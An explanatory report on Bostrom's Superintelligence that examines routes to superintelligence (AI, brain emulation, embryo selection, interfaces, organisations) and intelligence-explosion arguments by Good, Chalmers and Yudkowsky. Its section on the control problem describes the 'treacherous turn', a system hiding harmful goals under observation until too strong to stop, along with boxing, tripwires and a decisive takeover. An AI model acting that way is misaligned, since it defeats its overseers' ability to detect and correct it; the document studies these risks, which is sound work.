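# How superintelligence might arise, and how far plans to control it depend on the answer

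## What are the two questions, and what would count as a concrete route?

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Much of the later writing on the risks of advanced AI uses the book's vocabulary. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else. The definition does not specify what the intellect is made of or whether it is conscious. A computer program could meet it, and so could a scanned human brain running on fast hardware or, in principle, an enormous and very well organised group of people.

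Writers on superintelligence have mainly asked how it would come about and how people could keep it under control. Bostrom thought the two questions might be linked, because even if every route led to the same ultimate capabilities, the route might well affect how much say humans had over their use. If so, a plan for control can rest on an unstated assumption about the route. A route here means a causal sequence of named steps from present technology to superintelligence.

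### Takeoff and self-improvement

The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom says it starts when a machine matches the general ability of an ordinary adult with the information sources and tools of a developed country. It ends at "strong" superintelligence, which is far above the combined intellectual capacity of humanity. He defines both points by human ability in 2014, so later improvements in people do not change them.

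A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The length matters for control because it limits what people can do once the takeoff has begun. Over decades, governments can negotiate treaties and try one remedy after another. Over months, people can turn existing institutions and tools to the new problem but will build few new ones. Over hours, they must rely almost entirely on preparations made beforehand. How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts. Someone may think human-level AI is a century away and still expect superintelligence to follow within a week.

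Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same, could make a takeoff fast. Bostrom mostly pictures a single program, a "seed AI", that understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself. The term also covers a laboratory where many AI programs do the research behind the next model and none of them rewrites itself. When the process compresses years of AI progress into months or less, it is called an intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good. A takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement, since human researchers might take AI from human level to superintelligence themselves, though presumably more slowly.

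### The control problem

The control problem is how the builders of a superintelligence could ensure that it does what they intend. Bostrom distinguishes it from the more familiar problem of making sure that engineers serve the interests of an AI project's sponsor, which background checks, audits and other ordinary management tools exist to address. The control problem remains even when the engineers are perfectly loyal, because the system they build may act against the project.

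He thinks ordinary safety testing would not solve the problem. A system with harmful goals and enough foresight would behave well under observation while it was weak, and would act on those goals only once it was too strong for people to stop. He calls this a treacherous turn. It is his main reason for distrusting a good track record, and he insists that developers have some method of control in place before the system becomes superintelligent.

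Bostrom sorts the candidate methods into two classes. The first, capability control, limits what a system can do. Developers might let it affect the outside world only through approved channels, a form of containment he calls "boxing". They might run it on slow hardware or restrict its information, which he calls "stunting". They might also install tripwires, diagnostic tests that shut the system down at signs of dangerous activity, or arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating.

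Motivation selection shapes what a system wants, so that nobody needs to restrain it. Developers could write out its goals or rules explicitly. They could give it modest goals, such as answering questions while otherwise affecting the world as little as possible. They could specify a procedure for the system to work out suitable goals itself, for example by investigating what people would want after long reflection. Or they could start from a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human one, and raise its intelligence. Bostrom calls this last method augmentation. Whether developers can use it depends on how superintelligence arises, because it requires enhancing or emulating human brains rather than writing a new AI from scratch.

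### Where the book spends its pages

*Superintelligence* runs to about 260 pages before the notes. Chapter 1 covers the history of AI and expert forecasts. Chapter 2 covers the paths to superintelligence, and about seven of its thirty pages are on artificial intelligence itself. Chapter 3 is about the forms a superintelligence might take (faster than a human mind, composed of many minds, or better in quality), and chapter 4 is about the speed of the takeoff. In chapters 5 and 6, Bostrom asks whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world, and what powers the system would have. Chapters 7 and 8 cover its motives and the case for expecting catastrophe by default. Most of the rest is about control: the methods, the kinds of system they apply to, and the choice of values to install. Another chapter covers worlds with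 many competing systems, and the last two are about strategy.

*Taking superintelligence seriously*, Miles Brundage's 2015 review in the journal *Futures*, divides Bostrom's book into three parts that follow its subtitle, "Paths, Dangers, Strategies". This describes the contents fairly but suggests that the parts are closer in length than they are. Bostrom writes in the preface that the first couple of chapters discuss possible pathways, but that "the bulk of the book" is "about what happens after." He means after a breakthrough in AI, which includes the takeoff itself as well as the world in which a superintelligence already exists.

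He also told readers not to expect the chapter on paths to give a blueprint for programming a general AI, since none existed and he would not have published one if he had it. The chapter's brevity is therefore partly deliberate and doesn't prove that the argument has a gap. But it does mean that anyone who wants to know how far the conclusions about danger and control depend on the early chapters has to examine the premises one at a time.

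### Three arguments and their premises

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, by the philosopher Gregor Betz (2017), sets out those premises in an argument map, which records each claim with the claims that support it. The core of the map is three arguments, each supporting the next. The table shortens their premises and marks the ones that contain some idea of a route.

| Conclusion | Premises | Chapters | Route involved? |
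|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within this century is a serious possibility | There are alternative technological paths to it | 2 | Yes: "alternative paths" |
| | Intelligent systems can improve their own abilities, or people can use them to do so, which creates positive feedback | 4, 5 | Yes: "bootstrapping" |
| Existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome | Superintelligence is a serious possibility | 2–5 | Yes, through the premises above |
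| | A seed superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth, humans included, under its control | 6 | Yes: "seed" |
| | Orthogonality: ability does not determine final goals | 7 | No |
| | Instrumental convergence: whatever their final goals, superintelligent systems are likely to seek as many physical resources as possible | 7 | No |
| Control has to work through the system's values | Catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of a superintelligence explosion | 8 | Yes: "explosion" |
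| | Control works either through capability or through motivation | 9 | No |
| | Capability control is unreliable, because the system is likely to see ways to manipulate the world that people miss | 9, 12, 13 | No |

The case for a serious possibility rests entirely on two premises about routes, which support it in different ways. The premise about alternative paths raises the odds because, as Bostrom reasons, if one path is blocked, another may still succeed. To use invented figures, four independent paths, each with a one-in-five chance of success, give a chance of about 59 per cent that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.8⁴). The chance is lower if all four share an obstacle. Either way, the calculation gives a probability without describing the steps along any of the paths.

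The feedback premise does describe a process. Betz writes that intelligent systems "can (be used to)" improve their own abilities, which combines two different claims. One is the modest claim that people can use AI as a research tool to improve AI, and the other is the much bigger claim that an AI can take over the work and keep accelerating. Evidence for the first only weakly supports the second.

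Two claims in the argument for catastrophe, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, are about capable agents in general, so they don't depend on the route to superintelligence. Brundage illustrates orthogonality with an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count blades of grass, which would be odd in a human but is not contradictory. Instrumental convergence explains the danger, since such an agent could still use more resources, and people both control resources and are made of them.

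The premise about seizing the Earth's resources, however, depends on the route somewhat more than the map shows. Bostrom's argument for catastrophe relies on the claim that the first superintelligence might well gain a decisive strategic advantage. That is more plausible if the takeoff is fast and one project gets far ahead of the rest. He accepts that in a slow takeoff several systems of comparable strength could emerge together.

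Betz concludes that motivation selection is the only control method with a chance of averting the takeover, which goes somewhat beyond what the book supports. Bostrom doubts that any box or tripwire would hold a full superintelligence, but he recommends both as supplements and writes that a comparatively insecure method may be worth having if developers can easily add it to others. A safer reading of the book is that capability control is not enough on its own.

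Shorter restatements of the argument tend to lose the distinction between many paths and one process. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who thinks the threat very improbable, summarizes the argument: AI progress produces minds that can improve their own powers, repeated self-improvement brings on an explosion, and the result could end humanity. That version includes only one route. Its readers may think that refuting the explosion refutes the whole argument, although neither orthogonality nor convergence depends on an explosion.

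### Three standards for a route

Researchers in the field have complained that the first question gets too little attention. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, an undated set of slides, Shah splits any account of AI catastrophe into a development model, which covers how people come to build powerful AI, and a risk model, which covers how that AI leads to disaster. He argued that safety work needs a development model for its solutions to apply to real systems, and that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either kind of model. His slide on one well-known story, in which a machine maximises a fixed measure of value, has two question marks in place of a development model. *Threat Model Literature Review*, by members of DeepMind's safety team, also lists "Lack of development model" among the weaknesses of an argument that power-seeking AI will permanently disempower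 humanity. It counts the argument's generality as a strength, since the argument covers many narrower stories, but adds that this could also be a weakness because specificity matters.

The three standards below describe how specific a route must be to count as concrete. They are original to this report, and later sections apply them throughout.

1. Possibility: nothing known rules the route out. This is a low bar. Bostrom argues that the human brain, as a working template, strongly supports the claim that machine intelligence is ultimately feasible, and adds that it does not tell anyone when. A suspected obstacle is not enough to fail a route here. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, thought that AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, but said that nobody knew enough to offer more than informed guesses.

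2. Mechanism: someone has specified how each step produces the next, in quantities that people could measure. Bostrom's formula for the takeoff shows what it takes to fall short. He sets the rate of change in a system's intelligence equal to optimization power (design effort, weighted by quality) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). The structure is clear, but he calls the expression "merely qualitative" until somebody says how to quantify its terms. Without units, almost any history of AI progress would fit it. A mechanism meets this standard when a critic can name a measurement that would count against it.

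3. Evidence: each link in the sequence has empirical support of its own. Brundage, a sympathetic reviewer, judged that the case for a rapid explosion "hardly settles the issue". He cited the researcher Katja Grace, who had found surprisingly little evidence that funding for a technology, a stand-in for effort, bears strongly on how fast it then progresses. Grace's doubt falls on one link, and one is enough to matter, because links combine in the opposite way to alternative paths. If a route has five links, and each independently has a four-in-five chance of holding, the whole route has a chance of about one in three (0.8⁵).

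The standard a route has to meet depends on how someone wants to use it. Given the stakes, showing that a route is possible may well be enough to justify starting research on control early. Setting a tripwire requires more. One of Bostrom's tripwires would slow or pause a system whose abilities improved unexpectedly fast. To set it, developers need an expected rate of improvement, which requires a mechanism with numbers in it. A project that proposes to rely on augmentation also needs evidence, because the method is useless if someone else's newly written AI becomes superintelligent first.

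## Which routes did Bostrom describe, and what did he claim for them?

Bostrom's chapter on paths to superintelligence covers five: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (running a scanned human brain as a computer program), biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. As Brundage reports, he defended AI as the most plausible route. However, he could say less about the steps along this route than about those along the others. He expected emulation and biological enhancement to work eventually, and he thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce a superintelligence.

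### Artificial intelligence

Bostrom expected learning, handling uncertainty and forming concepts to be central to a human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of this part of his book for an online reading group, describes the ways of building one that he considered.

Programmers could rerun evolution on a computer. Evolution produced human intelligence, so a blind search can succeed, but Bostrom warns against concluding that success was likely. Any species able to ask how likely it was must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, however rare such planets are. He roughly calculated that the computing power needed would be out of reach for about a century. One commenter in the reading group estimated that $500 billion of supercomputers would fall short by 10 to 20 orders of magnitude, then suggested shortcuts that might make up much of the difference. The biggest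 was gradient descent, which adjusts all the parameters of a neural network together in whatever direction reduces its errors. Another commenter pointed out that the estimate covers only the simulated neurons and leaves out testing how intelligent each simulated creature is, which usually takes the most computation in such a search.

Programmers could instead borrow the brain's general principles and ignore the biological detail. In The Conversation in 2014, Bostrom listed some principles that researchers already knew, such as reinforcement learning, and guessed that perhaps only a few more remained to be found. Programmers could also work from pure mathematics. An existing mathematical design, AIXI, would be a superintelligent agent if anyone could run it, but it needs a physically impossible amount of computing power. The difficulty is finding an efficient design. The last option was the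 seed AI.

This path easily meets the standard of possibility. In 2014 it did not meet the standard of mechanism, because Bostrom had named ingredients but no sequence. He said the path was less clear than the others and might involve sudden jumps. Developers have since supplied a good part of the missing mechanism. They train very large neural networks by gradient descent, and they can measure how performance improves with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. This explains, with evidence, how the path leads as far as today's systems. Bostrom relied mainly on self-improvement to get from human level to superintelligence, and that step needs its own evidence.

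### Whole brain emulation

The engineering plan for emulation is much more explicit. It comes from a technical report that Bostrom wrote with his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg after a workshop of neuroscientists and computing experts. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divide the work into three stages:

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and image every slice with microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the workshop settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A compressed image of a whole human brain at roughly this resolution would fill about a billion terabytes.
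2. Interpretation. Software corrects distortions and fills gaps in the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the connections between neurons), identifies the cell types, and estimates how each part behaves. The result is a database of the brain's components.
3. Simulation. A computer runs a mathematical model of all those components, along with a simulated body and surroundings. Convincing surroundings would need only a tiny fraction of the computing power that the brain itself needs.

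The plan is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence. Engineers need a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If both are right, the behaviour of the whole follows. The engineers still have to understand neurons well enough to decide which of their properties to record.

That decision depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. An engineer can emulate an old computer by copying its logical operations and ignoring the electrons, because the logic does not depend on the details of the current. This does not work for turbulent water, where small eddies keep changing the large ones. The plan assumes that brains are like computers in this respect, and that a simplified model can replace everything below some level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if there is no such level,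 whole brain emulation is infeasible. They list eleven candidate levels, from brain regions down to quantum states, and an informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. The physicist Richard Jones, whom the reading group's notes cite, argues that an emulation would have to go down to individual molecules, and that this rules the project out.

The cost depends heavily on the level chosen. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for running one human brain at normal speed. FLOPS are arithmetic operations per second, and the years are the earliest in which $1 million would buy enough processing power. The first year assumes the faster trend in supercomputers, and the second assumes the slower trend in ordinary computers.

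| Level | What the model adds | Memory (terabytes) | Processing (FLOPS) | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Individual neurons, their connections and firing | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Electrical currents and ion channels within each cell | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals within each cell | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

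A billion-dollar project could start about 11 years earlier on the fast trend and 19 on the slow one. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. On the slow trend, only the billion-dollar project could start before then, in 2049.

The American supercomputer Frontier provides a rough check on the hardware forecast. In 2022 it became the first machine on the public rankings to pass 10¹⁸ FLOPS, at a cost of around $600 million. The forecast for a billion-dollar machine of that power was about 2023 on the slow trend and about 2008 on the fast trend. Cheaper, less precise chips might be good enough to simulate neurons, but this evidence supports using the later dates in the table.

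Brain mapping has further to go. In 2008 biologists had a complete wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but lacked detailed electrical measurements of its cells. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In April 2025 another consortium, MICrONS, published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing around 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than that sample, and a human brain is more than a million times larger.

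The mouse map is also important because the MICrONS researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the mouse's neurons while it was alive, before slicing the tissue. Researchers can use these paired data to test how much of a neuron's behaviour can be worked out from images of dead tissue, which is one of the roadmap's main uncertainties. A wiring map alone is well short of an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's stricter milestone for an invertebrate involves training an animal, scanning it, and checking whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to. The next steps are emulations of mice, then larger mammals, then people.

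Even a perfect human emulation would only be as intelligent as the person scanned. The simplest way to turn it into a superintelligence is to run it faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on the book, quotes Bostrom's illustrations that an emulation could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon at 10,000 times normal speed, and do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day at a million times. On the roadmap's trends, processing power per dollar rises tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, so the 10,000-fold speed-up would come 15 to 26 years after real-time emulation at the same cost. The million-fold speed-up is also limited by how fast signals can travel. A level 5 model updates 10,000 times per simulated second, so each update would have to finish in a tenth of a nanosecond. Light travels only about three centimetres in that time, so adding processors would not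 help if they could not exchange signals fast enough.

Bostrom thought incremental progress could produce the three technologies by very roughly mid-century, without a new deep theoretical breakthrough. He and Vincent Müller asked experts which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Emulation was chosen by 46 per cent of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence, but by none of the respondents from among the 100 most-cited AI authors.

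Of the five paths, whole brain emulation comes closest to meeting the standard of mechanism. Its steps can be measured, and its designers say what finding would show that it can't work. The evidence is good for hardware, growing for scanning, and thin for the claim that the brain's structure reveals its function. Bostrom expected crude, distorted emulations before faithful ones, and he thought the research would probably contribute to brain-inspired AI before producing even the crude ones.

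### Biological enhancement

The third path is to make people more intelligent. Bostrom thought better nutrition and similar measures would bring modest gains, and drugs would probably bring little. He took genetic selection more seriously, and he and the researcher Carl Shulman estimated how much it could raise intelligence.

In the basic version of embryo selection, a clinic reads the genomes of a couple's IVF embryos, predicts each one's IQ, and implants the one with the highest prediction. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated the gain in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that goes through their figures, they simulated ten million couples and assumed that the IQs of one couple's possible children have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Under that assumption, choosing the best of ten embryos gains an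 average of 11.5 points over choosing at random.

Simple arithmetic reproduces the gain of about 11.5 points from selecting the best of ten embryos. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and one standard deviation here is 7.5 points. The same calculation shows diminishing returns from adding embryos. The best of 100 gains about 19 points and the best of 1,000 about 24, so going from 10 embryos to 1,000 only about doubles the gain.

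These figures also assume that the clinic can predict the relevant genetic differences perfectly, which nobody could do in 2014. With an imperfect predictor, the gain shrinks in proportion to the correlation between the predicted and true genetic values. A correlation of 0.5 would cut 11.5 points to under 6. Later estimates are lower. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which extends Shulman and Bostrom's work with genetic data from 2016 and 2017, gives an upper bound of 9 points for the best of ten embryos. A more recent analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, gives a deliberate upper bound of 6. Gains of this size would matter to a family and perhaps to an economy, but they leave the child well within the human range. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50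 years.

Shulman and Bostrom saw more potential in iterated embryo selection. Laboratory staff would select the best embryos, extract stem cells from them, and turn those cells into sperm and eggs, which might take six months or less. The staff would then cross these to make new embryos and repeat the cycle. Ten generations of selection could fit into five years. The entry *iterated embryo selection*, on a forum for effective altruists, gives the theoretical gain as several standard deviations and identifies deriving sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells as the main obstacle. Shulman and Bostrom add that inbreeding would be a danger unless the programme started with many donors or used much of its selection to remove harmful genes.

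Bostrom thought that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Such an extreme outcome is uncertain because researchers fit genetic predictors to ordinary human variation, and nobody knows whether they hold far outside it. IQ also ranks people against each other, so it is unclear what a score above everyone's would measure. A commenter in the reading group argued that even someone far more gifted than the mathematician John von Neumann would lack the time and memory to become expert in every field, while a superintelligence must by definition excel in virtually all of them.

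Basic embryo selection therefore has a clear mechanism but would not lead to superintelligence. The iterated form might get further, but it depends on laboratory-made sperm and eggs, which have yet to be demonstrated in humans. It is also slow, because the selection might take five years and the resulting children would need about twenty more before they could do any research. Bostrom mainly hoped this path would produce a more competent generation to oversee the arrival of machine superintelligence, though he accepted that smarter computer scientists would make it arrive sooner.

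### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface connects the nervous system directly to a machine. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the brain, and software translates the brain's signals into commands or sends signals back. Devices in 2014 relieved the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, let paralysed patients communicate, or moved robot arms. Enthusiasts hope for implants that would give healthy people perfect recall and instant arithmetic.

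*SRG 4*, the reading group's summary of the rest of the chapter, lists several reasons Bostrom gave for doubting this path. Brain surgery carries serious health risks. A healthy person can already exchange information with a computer very well through eyes, ears and hands, and an implant has to beat them by enough to justify the operation. A faster connection would probably not help much, because the brain's own processing is likely to be the bottleneck. He also thought it infeasible to "download" knowledge from one brain to another, since each brain represents concepts in its own way and there is no common format to copy.

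I find no step in the proposal that leads from a restored ability to a superhuman one.

Nothing known rules out such a step, so the path counts as possible, but it has no mechanism for the part that matters. If the useful computation happens in the machine outside the skull, the path is a version of the first one.

### Networks and organisations

The last path is to improve how people work together. Bostrom had in mind faster communication, better-aligned incentives, less bureaucratic failure, and better ways of pooling what many people know. His example of a network that might one day become superintelligent was the internet as a whole. Writing, printing, money and the business firm are among the earlier steps of this kind, so organisation can clearly make groups more capable.

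How far it can take them is much less clear. *Superintelligence 5*, the group's notes on the following chapter, says that companies and governments move slowly compared with the people in them. One commenter had counted significant advances in science and technology per scientist and found that they fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed poor organisation, arguing that the scientific community cannot absorb most of what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had simply made the easy discoveries. Reform could bring enormous gains if the first explanation is right but would bring far smaller ones if the second is, and the count alone cannot settle which is correct.

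Nobody has given this path a unit of progress, such as how much a given reform adds to a group's ability to solve problems, so it fails the standard of mechanism. Its history is evidence of gradual improvement and little more. Another commenter suggested that a team of people with ever better AI tools would have no upper limit, and drew the obvious reply that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. (A collective made up entirely of AI systems is a different proposal.)

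### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot manage in practice, much as other animals cannot do some things that humans can, however long they try.

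The forms suit different tasks. In an example from the reading group's notes, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. Collectives do best on problems with parts that different members can solve and check separately.

Emulation leads most directly to speed superintelligence, and also to collective superintelligence, since anyone who has an emulation can copy it. Networks and organisations lead to the collective form. Biological enhancement is meant to produce quality superintelligence, as brain-computer interfaces would be if they worked. AI could lead to any of the three. Bostrom estimated that electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons, and software is easy to copy and edit. The hardware advantages apply to emulations too, which is why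 he thought machines would eventually far surpass enhanced brains.

Bostrom also argued that the forms of superintelligence are equivalent in the long run, because any one of them could develop the technology to create the others. He calls this having the same indirect reach. The argument requires the first system to be capable enough to do that research, so it offers less support for the biological and organisational paths, which may not produce a system that capable.

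### What the number of paths adds

Bostrom's inference that having several paths makes superintelligence more likely to arrive is sound as long as the paths can fail separately. A commenter on the chapter objected that "There aren't really many paths, and they are not independent", and Bostrom's own assessments partly support the objection. He had little hope for brain-computer interfaces. He thought enhanced people and better organisations would mostly speed up the development of machine intelligence, so they make the AI path more likely to succeed but are not much of an alternative to it.

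That leaves AI and emulation as the two main candidates. AI researchers have to discover efficient methods of thinking, whereas an emulation project copies methods that already work, so a failure to find the right algorithms would block only AI. Both routes depend on computing power, and a war or a lasting ban on research could stop both.

The inference also leaves open which path would reach superintelligence first, and Bostrom acknowledged that nobody knew. Having a second path doesn't protect against every later obstacle. For instance, the wall of complexity that Bengio suspected might limit human intelligence as well as AI. Emulation could then still produce minds that were faster and more numerous than ours, though perhaps no better in quality.

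## Does the intelligence explosion argument show that a route exists?

The idea that AI could reach superintelligence by improving itself is much older than Bostrom's book. I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its usual form.

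Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought that someone would probably build one in the twentieth century, which did not happen, and that it would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry", much as today's leading AI systems use large artificial neural networks.

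The argument has at least two gaps. First, Good compares the machine with any one person, but large teams build advanced machines, and a system that outdoes every individual engineer might still be a worse designer than the team that built it. Running many copies of the system might close this gap. Second, Good leaves open how much better each machine would be than the last. If the improvements shrink fast enough, the machines can keep improving without ever passing a fixed ceiling.

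### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to make the argument rigorous enough that opponents would have to say which part they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

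1. There will be AI before long (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using the abilities they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, in that people might prevent the work or the machines might not want successors.

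He argues for the first premise from brain emulation and from the success of evolution, much as Bostrom later did. Neither argument shows how anyone would build the system.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that can itself be easily improved to produce more intelligent ones. Human reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't extendible. Emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since a perfect copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers adds that if a method like emulation came first, emulated researchers could help look for an extendible one. Developers now make their best systems with machine learning, which is extendible in this sense, although its record so far doesn't show how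 much further it can be extended.

The third premise contains Good's argument, and Chalmers supports it by induction. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creators by some ratio. If greater intelligence makes it a correspondingly better designer, it can create a system more intelligent than itself by at least the same ratio, and so on up to AI++. Each step assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

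The argument depends heavily on this thesis. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But Chalmers also considers a series in which the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. However long that series runs, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only within one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

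His evidence for it is thin. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, led to a large difference in what they designed (a computer versus nothing of importance). Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, raises two objections. First, Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so we can infer little from his example about later generations. Second, many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same.

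Chalmers has a good answer to the second objection. He restates the argument without referring to intelligence, using instead any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and the other abilities that increase with it. He has no comparable answer to the first objection. None of the 27 authors who commented on his paper for a journal issue concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers found mildly disappointing.

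The induction would also be just as valid if each generation took a century. To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds a separate premise that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

### Working Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's formula for the takeoff puts time back in. With I for intelligence, O for optimization power (design effort) and R for recalcitrance (difficulty), it reads:

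dI/dt = O / R

At some stage, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do. Optimization power then rises as the system gets more intelligent. The simplest assumption is that the two rise in proportion, so a system twice as intelligent applies twice the design effort. How the takeoff proceeds then depends on how recalcitrance changes.

If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to I and growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I² and growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort and growth is linear.

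In all four cases in the table, the system does all the work and starts at a pace that would double its intelligence in a year if the pace never changed.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Rate of improvement | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | I² | 6 months | 1 year |
| Stays constant | I | 8 months | 7 years |
| Rises as √I | √I | 10 months | 61 years |
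| Rises as I | constant | 12 months | 999 years |

Someone who watched only the first doubling would struggle to tell these futures apart, especially with a noisy measure of intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that we cannot tell from measurements over a limited stretch whether growth is heading for infinity unless we already know the form of the curve. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The claim is only that a hyperbola might fit well for a while, until something the model leaves out takes over.

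Bostrom's own example uses falling recalcitrance. He supposes that outside researchers, working at a constant level of effort, have been doubling a system's capability every 18 months. Capability that grows exponentially under constant effort implies recalcitrance falling as 1/I. Now let the system join in, with a contribution that starts out equal to that of the outsiders and grows with its intelligence. If I is measured in multiples of its starting value and t in months, the equation becomes

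dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × I × (1 + I)

and its solution is I = q / (1 − q), where q = 2^(t/18 − 1). Intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, has grown about 25-fold after 17 months, and goes to infinity at 18. The outsiders alone would have managed a single doubling in that time.

Bostrom offers several reasons why recalcitrance might fall, or at least stay low. Programmers could quickly improve the first emulation, such as by adding neurons to parts of its cortex. A system that had learned from a small amount of text could go on to read the Library of Congress. A successful project could buy far more hardware. Finally, one missing insight might hold AI back for years, so that the system would go straight past human level when somebody found it.

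Commenters in *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's discussion of this chapter, replied that extra text and extra hardware are one-off gains that developers would probably have used up before reaching human level. One asked why a human-level system that could read very fast would not already have read most of the internet. This looks right in hindsight, since developers trained language models on much of the internet long before the models approached general human ability. The missing insight is conceivable, but another commenter noted that the same could be said of any technology, and Thorstad says that suggesting it restates the hope behind the hypothesis. The historical trend is therefore the strongest support for falling recalcitrance. Bostrom took it from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

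### Reinvested cognition

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treats the same problem as a question about returns on investment. An AI could work on improving its own thinking, by finding better algorithms or obtaining more computing power, and then use the improved thinking to make further improvements. Yudkowsky asks what return the AI would get on this work.

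He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, while warning that he doesn't intend an argument by analogy. In a pile of uranium, each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each one. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago in 1942 ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. With the same k from the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. How quickly the returns arrive therefore matters as well as how large they are. (Ord makes the time taken by each turn of the loop central to a later model.)

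Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI:

- k well below 1, a "fizzle". Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain in performance. If an AI that invests an amount of work w gets back only log(w), reinvestment adds almost nothing. For w = 1,000, the first return is about 6.908, and reinvesting it raises the total to only about 6.915.
- k slightly above 1, a "combustion". AI systems gradually take over more of the world's intellectual work, and economic growth speeds up smoothly.
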